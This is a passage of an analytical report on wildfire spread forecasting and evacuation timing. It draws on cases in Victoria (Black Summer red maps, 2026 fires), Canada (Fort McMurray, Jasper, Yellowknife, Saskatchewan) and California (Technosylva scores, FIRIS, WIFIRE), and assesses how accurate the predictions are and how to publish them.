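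Weather is another large source of error. The University of New South Wales (UNSW, 2024) notes that Australian methods tend to use one fixed value for inputs such as wind speed, although wind varies constantly from place to place and minute to minute. Its researchers built a mathematical model of this variation and connected it to Spark, the national simulation platform, whose version for fire agencies is called Spark Operational. They report that the resulting predictions match observed fires more closely.

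A model that varies the wind gives a range of outcomes, as k-PERIL and FSPro do. If the fire could reach a town anywhere from 4:30 to 8:00 p.m., an official planning an evacuation needs to know the earliest time, 4:30. But the range is useful only if the real outcome falls within it about as often as the model predicts, and agencies can check this only by comparing past forecasts with what happened.

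Vague wording makes the forecasts harder to check. In 2021, Victorian analysts had no standard terms for probability and often labeled a predicted area as the fire's "potential". That could mean a 5% chance or a 95% chance, so almost no outcome could prove the forecast wrong. Officials suggested using percentages, high- and low-risk zones, or a confidence bar like the national weather bureau's.

### The red maps of Black Summer

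During the 2019–20 season, known as Black Summer, the fire services of New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory for the first time regularly published maps of where fires might spread, according to Natural Hazards Research Australia (2024). Agencies elsewhere had released such maps only occasionally. Victoria's CFA, for example, sometimes published potential impact zones, including during that season's fires in East Gippsland.

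The "red maps" showed a fire's predicted spread over the next day or two, as Deakin University's *Funding success Timothy Neale* (2023) describes. They were popular, but that is weak evidence that they were accurate or that people used them well. One Victorian official pointed out that the red area did not show how quickly the situation could change. The Kilmore East fire reached Kinglake in a few hours, much less than the day or two the maps covered. A red map can help a family decide to pack tonight and leave in the morning, but it is the wrong tool for warning them to leave in the next ten minutes.

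Inquiries after the season recommended using spread predictions more in messages to the public, according to Natural Hazards Research Australia's *Predictions in public*. Two Victorian officials who reviewed the interview study said its findings matched themes from the state's Inspector-General for Emergency Management and the national royal commission on disaster arrangements. *The Predictions in Public Project* (Begg, 2025) lists these recommendations, better technology, public expectations and politics among the pressures on agencies to publish predictions. Agencies generally supported the idea but were unsure when to release the maps and how to fit them into existing warnings.

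### Should the public see the forecast?

Supporters of publication argue that residents need the forecast to make their own decisions. In Victoria many people can legally stay on their property, so an official cannot simply act on the forecast for them. A map may also prompt people to act when a written warning does not. At the royal commission, the lawyer questioning Rees read from a 2004 paper in which a CFA employee argued that the least prepared residents often wait for embers or flames before they respond. A prediction map gives them something to see while the roads are still open. One public information officer told Begg and colleagues that showing people the flames coming at them would "get people to move".

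Publication would also have bypassed some of the failures at Kilmore East. If the coordination center had posted its early-afternoon map, Kinglake's fire captain could have seen it without waiting for Kilmore to answer the phone. Some officials also thought openness would protect them, because if a decision turned out badly, people could at least see what information it was based on.

The main objection is that people will treat the edge of the red area as a boundary between danger and safety. "People will just focus in on a line," one planning officer said, even with explanatory text around it. Two houses 200 meters apart on either side of the edge face nearly the same risk, but the map colors one red and leaves the other blank. On Black Saturday, spot fires started 20 and even 40 km ahead of the main front, so a resident well outside a map of the front could have been in the path of one.

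People inside the red area can make the opposite mistake and expect everything in it to burn. Agencies often map the worst case, so on most days the fire will not spread that far, and repeated false alarms may make residents slower to leave. One incident controller accepted that risk, saying he would rather face criticism for frightening someone unnecessarily than for leaving them unprepared.

Blurring the edge, as another controller suggested, would help with the first mistake. Showing several levels of likelihood would help with both, but it would make the map harder to read in a hurry. Residents of fire-affected towns in New South Wales asked for simpler information, namely their own location in relation to the fire and the direction it was spreading, according to Natural Hazards Research Australia's *Community insight helps protect against bushfire injury and loss of life* (2024). These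 requests suggest a practical test for any design, which is whether a resident can, within a few seconds, find their house, see which way the fire is going and tell how old the forecast is.

A prediction map can also contradict the official warning. Someone may be inside an emergency warning polygon but outside the map's red area, perhaps because the polygon allows for embers and the map does not. If they trust the map, publishing it has made them less safe. It makes sense to print the current warning areas on the map, with an instruction to follow the warning wherever the two differ.

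Fear of legal liability seems a weaker reason for secrecy. Kissane reported in *Fires Royal Commission* that Rees told the commission some people had argued an incorrect map could make the agency liable, but he thought a disclaimer would solve the problem. Begg and colleagues cite legal research that found "no legal impediment to releasing reasonably accurate hazard information" in Australia. They consider the political risk greater. After a disaster, reporters could compare a published map with where the fire engines had gone and ask why an agency had not defended a town it had colored red. Withholding the map would not stop a royal commission from asking the same question.

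Maps might also replace conversations between officers and residents. One incident controller thought a community meeting was worth more than anything on the app, because an officer there could discuss a resident's own street. But residents rely on their phones during a fire. In *Predictions in Public* (Dootson and Kuligowski, 2024), one resident describes looking at the fire from a neighbor's place and then checking the app again to work out what was happening: "we were really living off it." Meetings work well before the season or during a fire that lasts for weeks, but they cannot reach people in the two hours before a front arrives.

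### Publishing maps in the 2026 fires

Agencies used this research during catastrophic fires in Victoria in early 2026. Chloe Begg, the CFA researcher who led the project on public maps, was working at the State Control Centre when it received a request to release prediction maps. She and her colleague Angela Gardner advised the staff on what the maps should include. Within two days the center had published nine maps of where fires could spread over the next 24 hours, according to Natural Hazards Research Australia's *Bushfire prediction maps to support safer, more informed communities*.

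This was a change from 2009, when even the officers running the fire did not receive the prediction maps. But the center was responding to a request, and Victoria still did not routinely publish such maps. Residents could not count on having one in the next fire, and the lack of a map did not mean there was no danger.

It is unclear whether the nine maps changed what people did. The research center describes the release as a success, but it also funds the project. Country News' *Fire inquiry report calls for overhaul* (2026) quotes Michael Galea, who chaired a parliamentary inquiry into the fires, calling it "remarkable that we did not see mass fatalities" in the conditions of January 9. Galea credited firefighters, volunteers and early warnings. Early warnings also include text messages, radio broadcasts and visits from neighbors, so his judgment doesn't show what the maps contributed. Researchers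 could learn more by asking residents when they first saw a map, which side of the red edge they were on and when they left.

The inquiry made 80 recommendations in a report tabled on July 28, 2026 (Richey, 2026, *Blueprint for next bushfire*). The Victorian government has until late January 2027, the middle of the next fire season, to respond.

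## Evacuating whole towns on a forecast: Canada since 2016

Canadian officials usually order everyone out of a threatened town, whereas many residents of Victoria, Australia, can legally stay and defend their homes. In three large evacuations since 2016, Canadian officials gave that order at very different stages of the fire.

| | Fort McMurray, Alberta | Yellowknife, Northwest Territories | Jasper, Alberta |
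|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 66,573 | about 20,000 | about 5,000 |
| Order | May 3, 2016, 1:53 p.m. (first neighborhoods) | August 16, 2023 | July 22, 2024, 10 p.m. |
| Fire's arrival | May 3, 2:31 p.m. | never | July 24, about 5:45 p.m. |
| Time between them | 38 minutes | – | about 44 hours |

### Fort McMurray: 38 minutes

An Alberta forestry aircrew found the fire at about 4 p.m. on May 1, 2016, when it covered two hectares and was 7 km southwest of the city. That night the regional municipality ordered people out of Gregoire and other areas on the city's edge, then let Gregoire's residents go home early the next morning. This timeline comes from the *May 2016 Wood Buffalo Wildfire Post-Incident Assessment Report* (2017), written by the consulting firm KPMG for the province's emergency agency.

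The fire then jumped the Athabasca River, a gap of about a kilometer. KPMG says it crossed during the night before May 3, but McGee (2024), in *Case study of the 2016 Fort McMurray (Horse River) Wildfire, Alberta*, says it crossed at noon on May 3. If KPMG is right, officials had most of the morning to respond after losing their best natural barrier.

The morning looked clear from the city because overnight weather had kept the smoke near the ground. At an 11:00 a.m. press conference, officials called fire conditions extreme and told residents to "be prepared to act on short notice." They also said an evacuation was a long way off and told people to get on with their lives and take their children to school, which many parents did.

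Staff at the emergency operations center prepared evacuation alerts at about noon. By 1:00 p.m. the fire was 1.2 km from the city, and 15 minutes later it came over the hills in full view. The center posted the first order on Twitter and Facebook at 1:53, for Abasand, Beacon Hill and Grayling Terrace. Flames entered Beacon Hill at 2:31, three minutes before the provincial alert system carried the order. If the center had sent its alerts at noon, people in Beacon Hill would have had two and a half hours to leave. Officials did not order the whole city to evacuate until 6:49 p.m., more than four hours after the fire reached Beacon Hill.

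Poor forecasting does not explain the delay. *A review of the 2016 Horse River wildfire* (2017), a study of the provincial forestry department by MNP, another consulting firm, judged the weather forecasts accurate and the fire modeling "insightful." It recommended working both more fully into planning and operations. The department, Alberta Agriculture and Forestry, said in its response, *2016 Horse River (Fort McMurray) Wildfire Review* (2017), that its fire weather forecasts now covered five or more days instead of one to three. It also put prediction specialists on duty from March 1 each year. Those changes give commanders better information, but municipal officials had to order the evacuation.

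In Alberta the local authority decides when to evacuate. The municipality's plan called for an alert followed by a staged evacuation, but did not cover evacuating the whole city. KPMG thought it unlikely that any Alberta municipality had planned for that. The province had no evacuation framework, and its fire models did not address when to evacuate a town. KPMG recommended that Alberta develop tools to help decide this, citing research on trigger points. It also suggested considering stronger enforcement powers, since Alberta law did not explicitly allow anyone to force residents to leave. Manitoba had given its police that power in 2013.

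Highway 63 was the main way out, north or south. Almost 88,000 people left the city and the surrounding region, about 60,000 of them to the south. Nearly 20,000 drove north to industrial work camps, and many later needed flights or police escorts to get back past the fire. The escorted convoys carried about 8,000 people in 2,600 vehicles. Others sheltered in Anzac, a community to the southeast, and had to flee again the following night.

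Two people died in a road accident during the evacuation, and nobody died as a direct result of the fire. KPMG credits the city's young population and residents who helped one another, for example by waking night-shift workers and picking up people without cars. A town with more elderly residents could not count on the same result if the order came as late. Only 24% of residents who answered an online survey agreed that the evacuation was well organized. Infotel reported that the fire chief, Jody Butz, later accepted that residents could perhaps have had clearer information earlier.

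### How Canadian analysts estimate a fire's arrival

Canadian fire analysts rely on the Fire Behaviour Prediction (FBP) System, a set of formulas that federal scientists fitted to experimental burns and observed wildfires. The calculation starts with a moisture code for dead needles and other fine fuel, which rises as the fuel dries. The system combines this code with wind speed to get the Initial Spread Index (ISI). Each forest type then has its own curve that converts the ISI into a rate of spread. For mature pine on flat ground, the curve is

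R = 110 × (1 − e^(−0.0444 × ISI))³,

where R is in meters per minute. Further adjustments allow for slope and for long-term drought.

Prometheus, a Canadian simulator, applies these speeds to a fire that is already burning. Burn-P3 simulates many possible ignitions and weather sequences to map how likely each area is to burn, which helps with planning before the fire season.

The table below is an illustrative projection for a fire 23 km from a town, the distance at Jasper. It uses a fine-fuel moisture code of 93.8, a very dry value from the Jasper fire, and assumes a steady wind toward the town, flat ground and no adjustment for drought.

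| Wind speed | Arrival through mature pine | Arrival through boreal spruce |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 48 hours | 22 hours |
| 20 km/h | 17 hours | 12 hours |
| 30 km/h | 8 hours | 7 hours |

In a light wind, the fire's predicted arrival time depends heavily on whether the analyst has mapped the forest correctly. The forest type hardly matters when the wind is strong, but a modest error in the wind forecast can then halve the time available.

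### Jasper: 44 hours

At 7:05 p.m. on July 22, 2024, lightning started three fires in Jasper National Park, 23 km south of the town, and they soon merged. Most crews first went to a fourth fire, 7 km east of town, because it was closer. The Canadian Forest Service's *Jasper Wildfire Complex 2024* (2025), a reconstruction that Parks Canada commissioned, found that the southern fire was burning in the treetops within ten minutes. By 11 p.m. it covered more than 3,500 hectares.

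Parks Canada and the municipality ran the response under unified command. They issued an evacuation alert at 8 p.m. and an order at 10 p.m. because the fire was growing rapidly in extreme conditions, according to Parks Canada's *The 2024 Jasper Wildfire*. Jasper has about 5,000 permanent residents, as Town and Country Today's *How did we get here?* (2024) notes, but the evacuation came at the height of the tourist season. Parks Canada counts more than 20,000 evacuees, and Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2025) put the number at 25,000.

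The weather station nearest the ignition recorded sustained winds of 21 km/h that evening. Based on the middle row of the table, the fire could have reached Jasper between early morning and noon the next day if that wind had lasted. One of the highways out of town ran through the burning valley. Officials also had to find thousands of campers and hikers in the dark, so they had good reason not to wait for a more precise forecast.

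The fire took almost 47 hours to reach the town, close to the 48 hours in the table for pine and a light wind. The match is a coincidence, because the fire slowed at night and made up the lost time in fast runs. On the afternoon of July 24 it covered 4 km in 54 minutes. The pine curve gives about 0.44 km/h for the conditions measured in the valley at the time, so an analyst using it would have expected those 4 km to take about nine hours.

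The curve assumes that the wind at ground level drives the fire. Winds in the valley were only 3 to 10 km/h, but the fire's rising column of hot air pulled in much stronger ones. Mountain pine beetles had also killed many of the trees years earlier, leaving dry wood and letting sun and wind reach the forest floor. An FBP curve for forest full of dead fir came closer to the observed speed but was still too low. More detailed physical models can represent feedbacks between a fire and the wind it creates, but the Canadian Forest Service says they need too much computing power and data for near-real-time predictions.

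The same study estimated the fire's intensity with a simple FBP formula, 300 × the spread rate (R) × the fuel burned in kilograms per square meter. A spread rate of 74.1 meters a minute and 8.6 kg of fuel give about 191,000 kilowatts per meter of front, nearly 50 times the intensity crews can attack directly.

At about 5:45 p.m. the smoke column collapsed, probably throwing embers more than 2 km into and around the town. The fire destroyed 358 structures, but firefighters saved about two-thirds of the town. Firefighter Morgan Kitchen died on August 3 while working on the fire. The scientists say early recognition of the danger made a timely evacuation possible. The usual formulas would have badly underestimated the speed of the final run, but the evacuation order did not depend on predicting it.

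The municipality's own review, by Satya Inc. and Respond Planning & Communications, praised the unified command but concluded that the Alberta government's involvement had distracted commanders, Global News reported. The review also called for clearer evacuation protocols, according to The Hill Times' *Wildfire response needs to improve before another national park burns* (2025). Premier Danielle Smith demanded an apology, according to Shokeir's *Two Jasper wildfire reports analyze key factors in rapid spread* (2025). The municipality had helped run the command that its review praised, so an outside evaluation, which MNP was due to finish in spring 2026, would carry more weight.

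Parks Canada had made a similar choice at Waterton Lakes National Park in 2017. The Government of Alberta found that the agency ordered a precautionary evacuation on September 8 and that the Kenow fire made its major run on the night of September 10.

### Was Yellowknife a false alarm?

On August 16, 2023, officials evacuated Yellowknife, the capital of the Northwest Territories, along with N'dilo, Dettah and the Ingraham Trail, because of a wildfire. The fire had destroyed three structures in another community three weeks earlier. It grew very little after Yellowknife's residents drove or flew south, and it never reached the city. Residents could start returning on September 6, according to CKLB Radio's *GNWT scorched in critical report over response to 2023 wildfires*.

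The outcome alone is weak evidence of whether the order was right. If a reviewer initially thinks the true chance of arrival was equally likely to be 10% or 50%, learning that the fire stayed away should raise their confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 64%, because a fire with a 50% chance of arriving stays away half the time. The fire may also have stayed away partly because of the city's work on fire defenses. KPMG praised that work in an early presentation on the response, according to Cabin Radio's *KPMG releases initial observations about Yellowknife's evacuation* (2024).

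The decision should be judged by the fire's chance of reaching the town, as officials could reasonably have estimated it on August 16. It is unclear whether they had an estimate or what it was, but a rough calculation can show how high the chance needed to be to justify evacuating.

Three weeks away from home for 20,000 people comes to 420,000 days, or about 1,150 years. If a day of displacement is a tenth as bad as losing a day of life, the evacuation does as much harm as losing 115 years of life, or about three deaths if each victim would have lived another 40 years. If an early evacuation would save 30 people who would otherwise have died when the fire reached the city, the order was worthwhile as long as the fire had more than about a 10% chance of getting there. If it would save 100, the threshold falls to 3%.

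The number of deaths is the weakest estimate in this calculation. The Camp Fire and the Mati fire killed many people, but Fort McMurray evacuated at the last minute with no deaths from the flames. Someone who expected Yellowknife to do equally well could argue that officials should have waited. On these assumptions, if a late evacuation would have killed only two people, three weeks of displacement would not be justified even if the fire were certain to reach Yellowknife.

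That argument is hard to accept because Yellowknife has only one highway south. At two people to a car, its 20,000 residents would fill 10,000 cars, which would need about 17 hours to leave at the 600 cars an hour in the Julian traffic simulation. Warning people and letting them pack would add to that time. Flights shorten the evacuation, but smoke can ground aircraft and slow traffic. In the projection above, a fire in pine with a 20 km/h wind travels 23 km in 17 hours, so the trigger boundary would be at least that far away. Fort McMurray's drivers could go north or south, but the fire still closed the highway intermittently.

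On this evidence the order was probably sound. A fire that had already burned structures elsewhere was threatening a city with one road out, and a one-in-ten chance of it reaching the city would have justified the order under fairly cautious assumptions about deaths. A forecast of a 1% chance would change that conclusion. Agencies could make such decisions easier to assess by recording the estimated chance of the fire arriving, the expected time to clear the city and when the road might close.

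Keeping people away until September 6 needs a separate justification from ordering them out on August 16. Each extra day kept 20,000 people from their homes, while the chance of the fire arriving changed as crews worked and the weather shifted. Officials may still have had reasons to keep people out after the immediate danger eased. At Fort McMurray, for example, officials wanted critical services working before residents returned.

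Residents bear much of the cost of such caution, and those with little money have the most trouble leaving. After the Fort McMurray fire, Alberta announced emergency payments of C$1,250 per adult and C$500 per dependent, and the Canadian Red Cross gave more. The first residents could return after about four weeks, so Alberta's payment came to roughly C$45 a day per adult.

Officials have different incentives, since an inquiry is much more likely to blame them for a late order than for an unnecessary one. They may therefore order an evacuation at a lower probability than residents would choose. If governments paid evacuees' reasonable costs, they would bear more of the cost of their own caution and help poorer residents leave. This might also limit the loss of trust after an evacuation that turns out to be unnecessary.

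KPMG's review of Yellowknife's evacuation mainly criticized unclear roles between government agencies and poor communication, according to Cabin Radio's *Six takeaways from KPMG's review of Yellowknife's evacuation*. The firm made 26 recommendations. The communication failures left residents confused and stressed, Radio Canada International's *Poor communication caused confusion & stress in Yellowknife evacuation* (2024) reports, though the city manager said "we made the best decisions we could." The Government of the Northwest Territories has since rewritten its emergency plan to clarify roles, according to its *GNWT Receives After-Action Review on 2023 Wildfire Response*.

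### Saskatchewan and Manitoba in 2025

Fires in Canada burned 8.9 million hectares in 2025, the second-largest area on record for a fire season. About half of that was in Saskatchewan and Manitoba. In Saskatchewan, 514 fires burned about 2.9 million hectares and more than 10,000 people had to leave their homes, according to MNP's *Review of the 2025 Saskatchewan Wildfire Season* (2026), which the province's public safety agency commissioned.

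MNP found that Saskatchewan's evacuation orders were inconsistent and often late, and that communities had no standard triggers for knowing when an order would come. Towns that took in evacuees often had little notice of their arrival. Staff registered evacuees on paper, and the process quickly broke down because there were so many people, resulting in backlogs and duplicate files.

Confusion over who was in charge made matters worse. Local governments in Saskatchewan normally run evacuations, but the responsible minister can take control in a provincial emergency and did so on May 29. After that, neither the agency's staff nor local officials were sure who was responsible for evacuations. The province also ran two coordination centers with overlapping roles. One had spent the spring on an opioid crisis in Saskatoon and had begun daily wildfire reports only two days before the emergency declaration.

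MNP recommended better fire behavior modeling and risk maps, partly to support decisions during a fire. These would help communities judge how soon they might need to leave. But nine years after the Fort McMurray fire, Saskatchewan still lacked agreed triggers for an evacuation order, which it could have set using the forecasts it already had.

MNP drew on 66 interviews, 23 focus groups and about 3,000 documents, but it did not independently verify most of what people told it, and its public survey did not use a representative sample. The review is stronger evidence of confusion than of how many hours' warning each town received. Saskatchewan would need to publish the time of each order and the time the fire arrived, as KPMG did for Fort McMurray, before anyone could measure the warning times.

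## Automated detections and spread predictions in California command since 2019

In California, software starts predicting a wildfire's spread as soon as a dispatcher records the fire, often before any crew has seen it. The California Department of Forestry and Fire Protection (CAL FIRE) asked for ideas in April 2019, after two devastating fire seasons, and received 131 proposals. It chose Technosylva, which makes fire modeling software, and tested the software in four of its regional units that autumn. A statewide contract followed in mid-2020, according to *Implementation of Wildfire Technology Solution in California* (SeLegue and Ramirez, 2021). Phillip SeLegue runs CAL FIRE's intelligence program, and Joaquin Ramirez was Technosylva's president.

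### From an alert to a map

The first sign of a wildfire in California may come from ALERTCalifornia, a mountaintop camera network based at the University of California San Diego. Each camera turns a full circle every two minutes. When software detects possible smoke, it alerts a command center, where staff check the image and decide whether to send a crew, according to Inquirer's *AI use in fighting wildfires increases as their threat rises*. Dispatchers had previously used the cameras mainly to verify 911 calls. CAL FIRE tested automatic detection at five centers in 2023, according to YubaNet (2023), then extended it statewide.

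On land where the state is responsible for firefighting, the camera software detected 22% of fires in 2024 before anyone called 911, Firehouse's *FireFusion 2025* (2025) reports. Satellites can also be slower than callers. In the Lizzie fire of October 30, 2023, the 911 call came at 2:49 p.m. and a weather satellite detected the fire at 2:57, according to slides by Altıntaş and Block.

Once the dispatcher enters the fire into the dispatch system, Technosylva's Wildfire Analyst program receives the location and simulates the fire's spread within seconds. It uses Rothermel's equation, a vegetation map divided into 30-meter cells and an hourly weather forecast on a 2-kilometer grid. It also estimates how many people and buildings are in the fire's path. A user checks the nearest cameras to see whether the prediction looks plausible, adds information and publishes the result to a shared map,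 where chiefs can also follow engines and aircraft. Crews get a one-page report on their phones or tablets as soon as the fire is in the dispatch system, so they may read it before anyone has checked the prediction.

The software also gives the fire an Initial Attack Assessment, a score from 1 to 5 for how hard it will be to stop in the first hour or two. This score combines two others (Cardil, Jiménez-Ruano and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the suppression difficulty of wildland fires for initial attack response*). One describes the fire's behavior, and a fire advancing at 0.5 km/h with 2-meter flames gets a 3. The other describes the terrain, including how easily crews can reach the fire, move through the vegetation and build a fire line. The example fire would get an overall score of 3 on easy ground and 5 on the hardest. A fire with the most extreme behavior gets an overall score of 5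 on any terrain.

A supervisor who sees a large fire on camera can add resources to the first dispatch without waiting for a crew to report back. A high score could prompt the same decision. It could also affect what kind of help to send, because steep ground slows hand crews and increases the need for aircraft. But in its slides in the National Academies' *Fire Intelligence Briefing*, CAL FIRE says only that the score "could be decision-support for augmenting dispatches." It is unclear how often the score has led anyone to send more engines or aircraft.

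Scores may help most when several fires need the same crews. On August 16, 2021, CAL FIRE was fighting ten wildfires with 10,700 firefighters (Lanclos, 2021, *CAL FIRE Applies New Predictive and Tactical Tools to Fight Ferocious Fires*).

If the hillside fire keeps growing, the software reruns the simulation each time it gets a new outline of the fire from FireGuard, a US military program that uses satellites and drones. FireGuard can update its outlines every 10 minutes, at a resolution of about 400 meters. A square 400 meters on a side covers 16 hectares, while CAL FIRE aims to keep 95% of fires under about 4 hectares (10 acres). FireGuard is therefore more useful for following a fire that has escaped than for judging one that crews might still stop. SeLegue told Firehouse that FireGuard's outlines have become almost exact since 2019.

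### What the score predicts

Cardil and colleagues compared the scores with the outcomes of 26,907 California fires from 2020 to 2023. They counted a fire as stopped if it stayed under 4 hectares. The escape counts below are calculated from their success rates.

| Score | Fires | Stopped under 4 hectares | Escaped (approximate) | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,220 | 98.3% | 327 | 18 hectares |
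| 2 | 2,175 | 95.5% | 98 | 204 hectares |
| 3 | 4,246 | 94.5% | 234 | 223 hectares |
| 4 | 809 | 92.8% | 58 | 574 hectares |
| 5 | 457 | 84.2% | 72 | 1,731 hectares |

Fires that scored 5 were about nine times as likely to escape as fires that scored 1. Fires that scored 4 or 5 accounted for less than 5% of all fires but 42% of the burned area. A commander with too few crews for several new fires therefore has good reason to look at the scores.

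A low score is much weaker evidence that a fire is safe to leave to a small crew. About 41% of the fires that escaped had a score of 1, because so many fires received that score, while only about 9% had a score of 5.

The study cannot show whether using the scores helped crews stop fires. If dispatchers sent more help to high-scoring fires, the success rates make those fires look less dangerous than they were. The researchers had no data on how many engines, crews or aircraft went to each fire, but they had arrival times for 9,886 fires. Faster arrival improved the chance of stopping a fire on accessible ground but made little difference on the most difficult terrain.

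CAL FIRE stopped 89.5% of its fires that scored 5, compared with 81.1% for other agencies. The researchers credit CAL FIRE's more aggressive response, but the agencies also protect different land, which may explain some of the gap. The figures also seem to contain an error, because the overall success rate for fires that scored 1 is 98.3%, which is higher than the rates for both groups that make up the total (97.9% and 97.2%).

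During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, the software simulated 360 California fires in four days. Nine scored 5, including the Palisades and Eaton fires, but the other seven stayed under 4 hectares. The Hurst and Kenneth fires scored only 3 but grew to 323 and 426 hectares. The score identified the Palisades and Eaton fires as hard to stop, but an evacuation also requires a forecast of where the fire will go and when.

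### Mapping fires from the air

A dispatch record gives the simulation a single starting point, which is soon out of date. The Fire Integrated Real-Time Intelligence System (FIRIS) sends an aircraft with an infrared camera to find the fire's edge. The crew traces the perimeter from the video and transmits it to WIFIRE, a laboratory at UC San Diego. WIFIRE's Firemap program simulates the fire's spread from that perimeter, and analysts share the map and forecast with the incident commander.

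The Orange County Fire Authority ran a 150-day pilot in Southern California from August 2019 to January 2020 with $4.5 million from the state. The pilot's after-action review, attached to the authority's *Comments on 2020 Wildfire Mitigation Plans* (2020), records over 45 fires, more than 60 flights and 225 models.

The team aimed to produce a first forecast within 15 minutes of learning a fire's location, map the perimeter within five minutes of the aircraft's arrival, and update the map every 15 minutes. Analysts at a center in Los Angeles started work before the aircraft got there, using cameras, satellites and 911 reports. They labeled forecasts with the time, the source of the fire's location and their confidence in it.

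In the Maria fire, officials used FIRIS predictions to order evacuations within 20 minutes of dispatch. In the Tick fire, Los Angeles County decided who needed to leave within 15 minutes of receiving a perimeter and forecast. Other fires took longer to map, including the Saddle Ridge fire, which started at 9:03 p.m. on October 10, 2019, and grew to 200 acres within an hour. The aircraft had to divert to it and delivered the first full perimeter 109 minutes after the fire started.

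These examples come from the program's own managers. They also reported that forecasts had reduced the number of people evacuated, but did not estimate how many would have left otherwise. By their count, the forecasts informed evacuation decisions affecting 315,000 homes and 406,000 residents. That is only 1.3 people per home, so at least one of the totals is probably wrong.

The review found several weaknesses in the pilot. The program began after the fire season had started, and some commanders were reluctant to order an aircraft they did not know how to use or pay for. Agencies had too little training to gain confidence in WIFIRE's forecasts. Mapping a perimeter was quick for small fires but slower for large ones. A WhatsApp channel for coordinating flights grew to several hundred users and became unmanageable. People in the field struggled to follow live data while working, so the review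 recommended a simple static map sent to crews by text.

Cal OES and CAL FIRE have operated FIRIS jointly since July 2023. Cal OES's *Governor Newsom highlights robust investments in fire prevention and cutting-edge firefighting technology* reports that FIRIS has flown more than 2,000 missions since 2019. StateScoop's *California officials highlight AI, FireSat and predictive technologies* notes that this total includes searches for missing people and hazardous material spills. CAL FIRE also has its own mapping aircraft, Intel 641.

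### Five-day forecasts in the Los Angeles fires

WIFIRE's first forecasts covered only a fire's early hours. In *Actionable Fire Modeling in Firemap for Extended Attack Decision Support*, Altintas, Purawat and colleagues (2025) describe how they extended the range to five days. They added two models, ELMFIRE and GridFire, that map the probability of burning, as FSPro does. Users can set a slider from 1% to 100% to show all the land above that probability.

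The team tried the new forecasts in January 2025. On the afternoon of January 7, it ran ELMFIRE using an aircraft's map of the Palisades fire, and Cal OES gave the result to its planning unit. The forecast extended through January 12, but by the early hours of January 8 the fire had already reached the limits of the area forecast to have the lowest probability of burning.

The researchers acknowledge that the fire spread faster than they had forecast. A planner who looked only at the areas forecast as most likely to burn would have badly underestimated the danger that night. Still, one fire cannot prove that the probabilities were wrong, since unlikely events sometimes happen.

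The team ran its first five-day forecast for the Eaton fire on January 8, the day after the fire started. The fire did not spread as far northwest as predicted, which the researchers attribute to firefighting, but the rest of the forecast resembled the final burned area. Cal OES found that the long forecasts gave it new insight. WIFIRE is now adapting the models to forecast the next 12 to 24 hours, which is more useful for deciding which communities to evacuate.

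### How accurate are the predictions?

The main published test of Technosylva's spread predictions is *Performance of operational fire spread models in California* (2023), by Cardil and colleagues from the company and CAL FIRE. It covers 1,853 fires from 2019 to 2021. The team started each simulation from the first FireGuard outline and ran it for up to eight hours without human correction, then compared the predicted speed of spread with the speed shown by later outlines.

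The predicted speed of fire spread was off by 47% on average. The error was 26% in shrubs, 38% in grass and about 67% in timber, where the predictions were usually too slow. Suppose a timber fire 4 km from a town is moving at 2 km/h and will arrive in two hours. A prediction 67% too low would put the speed at 0.66 km/h and the arrival about six hours away, and an official might postpone an evacuation order that should go out immediately.

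In a live fire, an analyst can reduce such errors by correcting the wind or fuel data, which the test did not allow. But the test was easier than real use because it started from an outline of the fire, while the first report a crew receives usually starts from a dispatch location. Cardil and colleagues found that these locations are sometimes outside the area that burned. The test also compared only speeds, so a forecast with the right speed but the wrong direction would have scored well.

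After the test, the researchers adjusted their timber settings to fit the same fires and reduced the error to 37%. They would need to test the new settings on other fires to show that the improvement was real.

Independent evidence on this type of model is older and more discouraging. Cruz and Alexander (2013) reviewed 1,278 predictions from 49 sets of observations and classed only 35 as exact. Average errors ranged from 20% to 310%, with slightly more than half of the sets between 51% and 75%, and the models tended to underpredict speed. The review did not test Technosylva's product, but it suggests that an error of 47% is reasonable for an automatic forecast. That is still above the 35% that Cruz and Alexander considered a reasonable standard for research, according to Cardil.

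Sixteen of the 19 authors on the study of attack scores worked for Technosylva or CAL FIRE. This does not make the findings wrong, but outsiders would have trouble checking them because the underlying data are classified. Even less evidence is available on WIFIRE's accuracy. The FIRIS review calls dozens of WIFIRE's forecasts for the 2017 Lilac fire "demonstrably accurate" without giving an error rate.

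### Why predictions fail in the worst fires

The wind that makes a fire dangerous can also ground the aircraft that map it, as happened over Los Angeles on January 7, 2025. Satellites can fill part of the gap, but a fire moving at 5 km/h advances more than 800 meters between ten-minute updates, enough to cross several blocks of houses.

Embers can make the simulation's starting perimeter outdated even sooner. Technosylva's software includes a spotting model, but it cannot pinpoint each new fire. If an ember ignites a slope a kilometer ahead of the main fire, the next prediction will come too late for the people below that slope unless someone has reported the new fire.

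The wind forecast is another weak point in steep country. One cell of a 2-kilometer weather grid can contain a ridge, a canyon and the slope between them, each with different winds. Large fires also create their own wind, as at Jasper. These problems cause errors in both directions. Cardil found that the software tended to predict spread that was too fast in strong wind and too slow in light wind. In timber, predictions in strong wind had little average bias, but their errors varied very widely, so a chief could not correct a forecast by adding a fixed margin.

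The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has warned that limited data on rare events can hinder AI forecasts of extreme wildfires, according to Axios' *AI's growing role in wildfire response* (2026).

### Modeling fire from house to house

Standard US fire models treat built-up areas as unburnable, so their forecasts can be wrong even when the wind and perimeter are right. Moran, Seielstad and Pietruszka (2025), in *Three fuel models for predicting urban fire spread*, show the effect in simulations of Colorado's 2021 Marshall fire, which burned into suburbs. The simulated fire covered 40% less land than the real one when built-up areas couldn't burn, and 30% more when the less dense built-up areas and the roads could. The second simulation overlapped better with the real fire, and overestimating the spread is the safer error for an evacuation.

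Their method is meant as a stopgap. They averaged the speeds of seven fires in built-up areas and got 0.81 km/h. They then searched for fuel settings that would make Rothermel's equation produce roughly that speed in very dry, windy weather, even if no real vegetation had those properties. Existing software can therefore use the settings during a fire.

The seven speeds varied widely around that average, from 0.2 to 1.78 km/h. A fire would cross a neighborhood 2 km wide in ten hours at the lowest speed and in 67 minutes at the highest. The speeds had almost no correlation with the wind at nearby weather stations, perhaps partly because those stations did not capture the wind at the fire.

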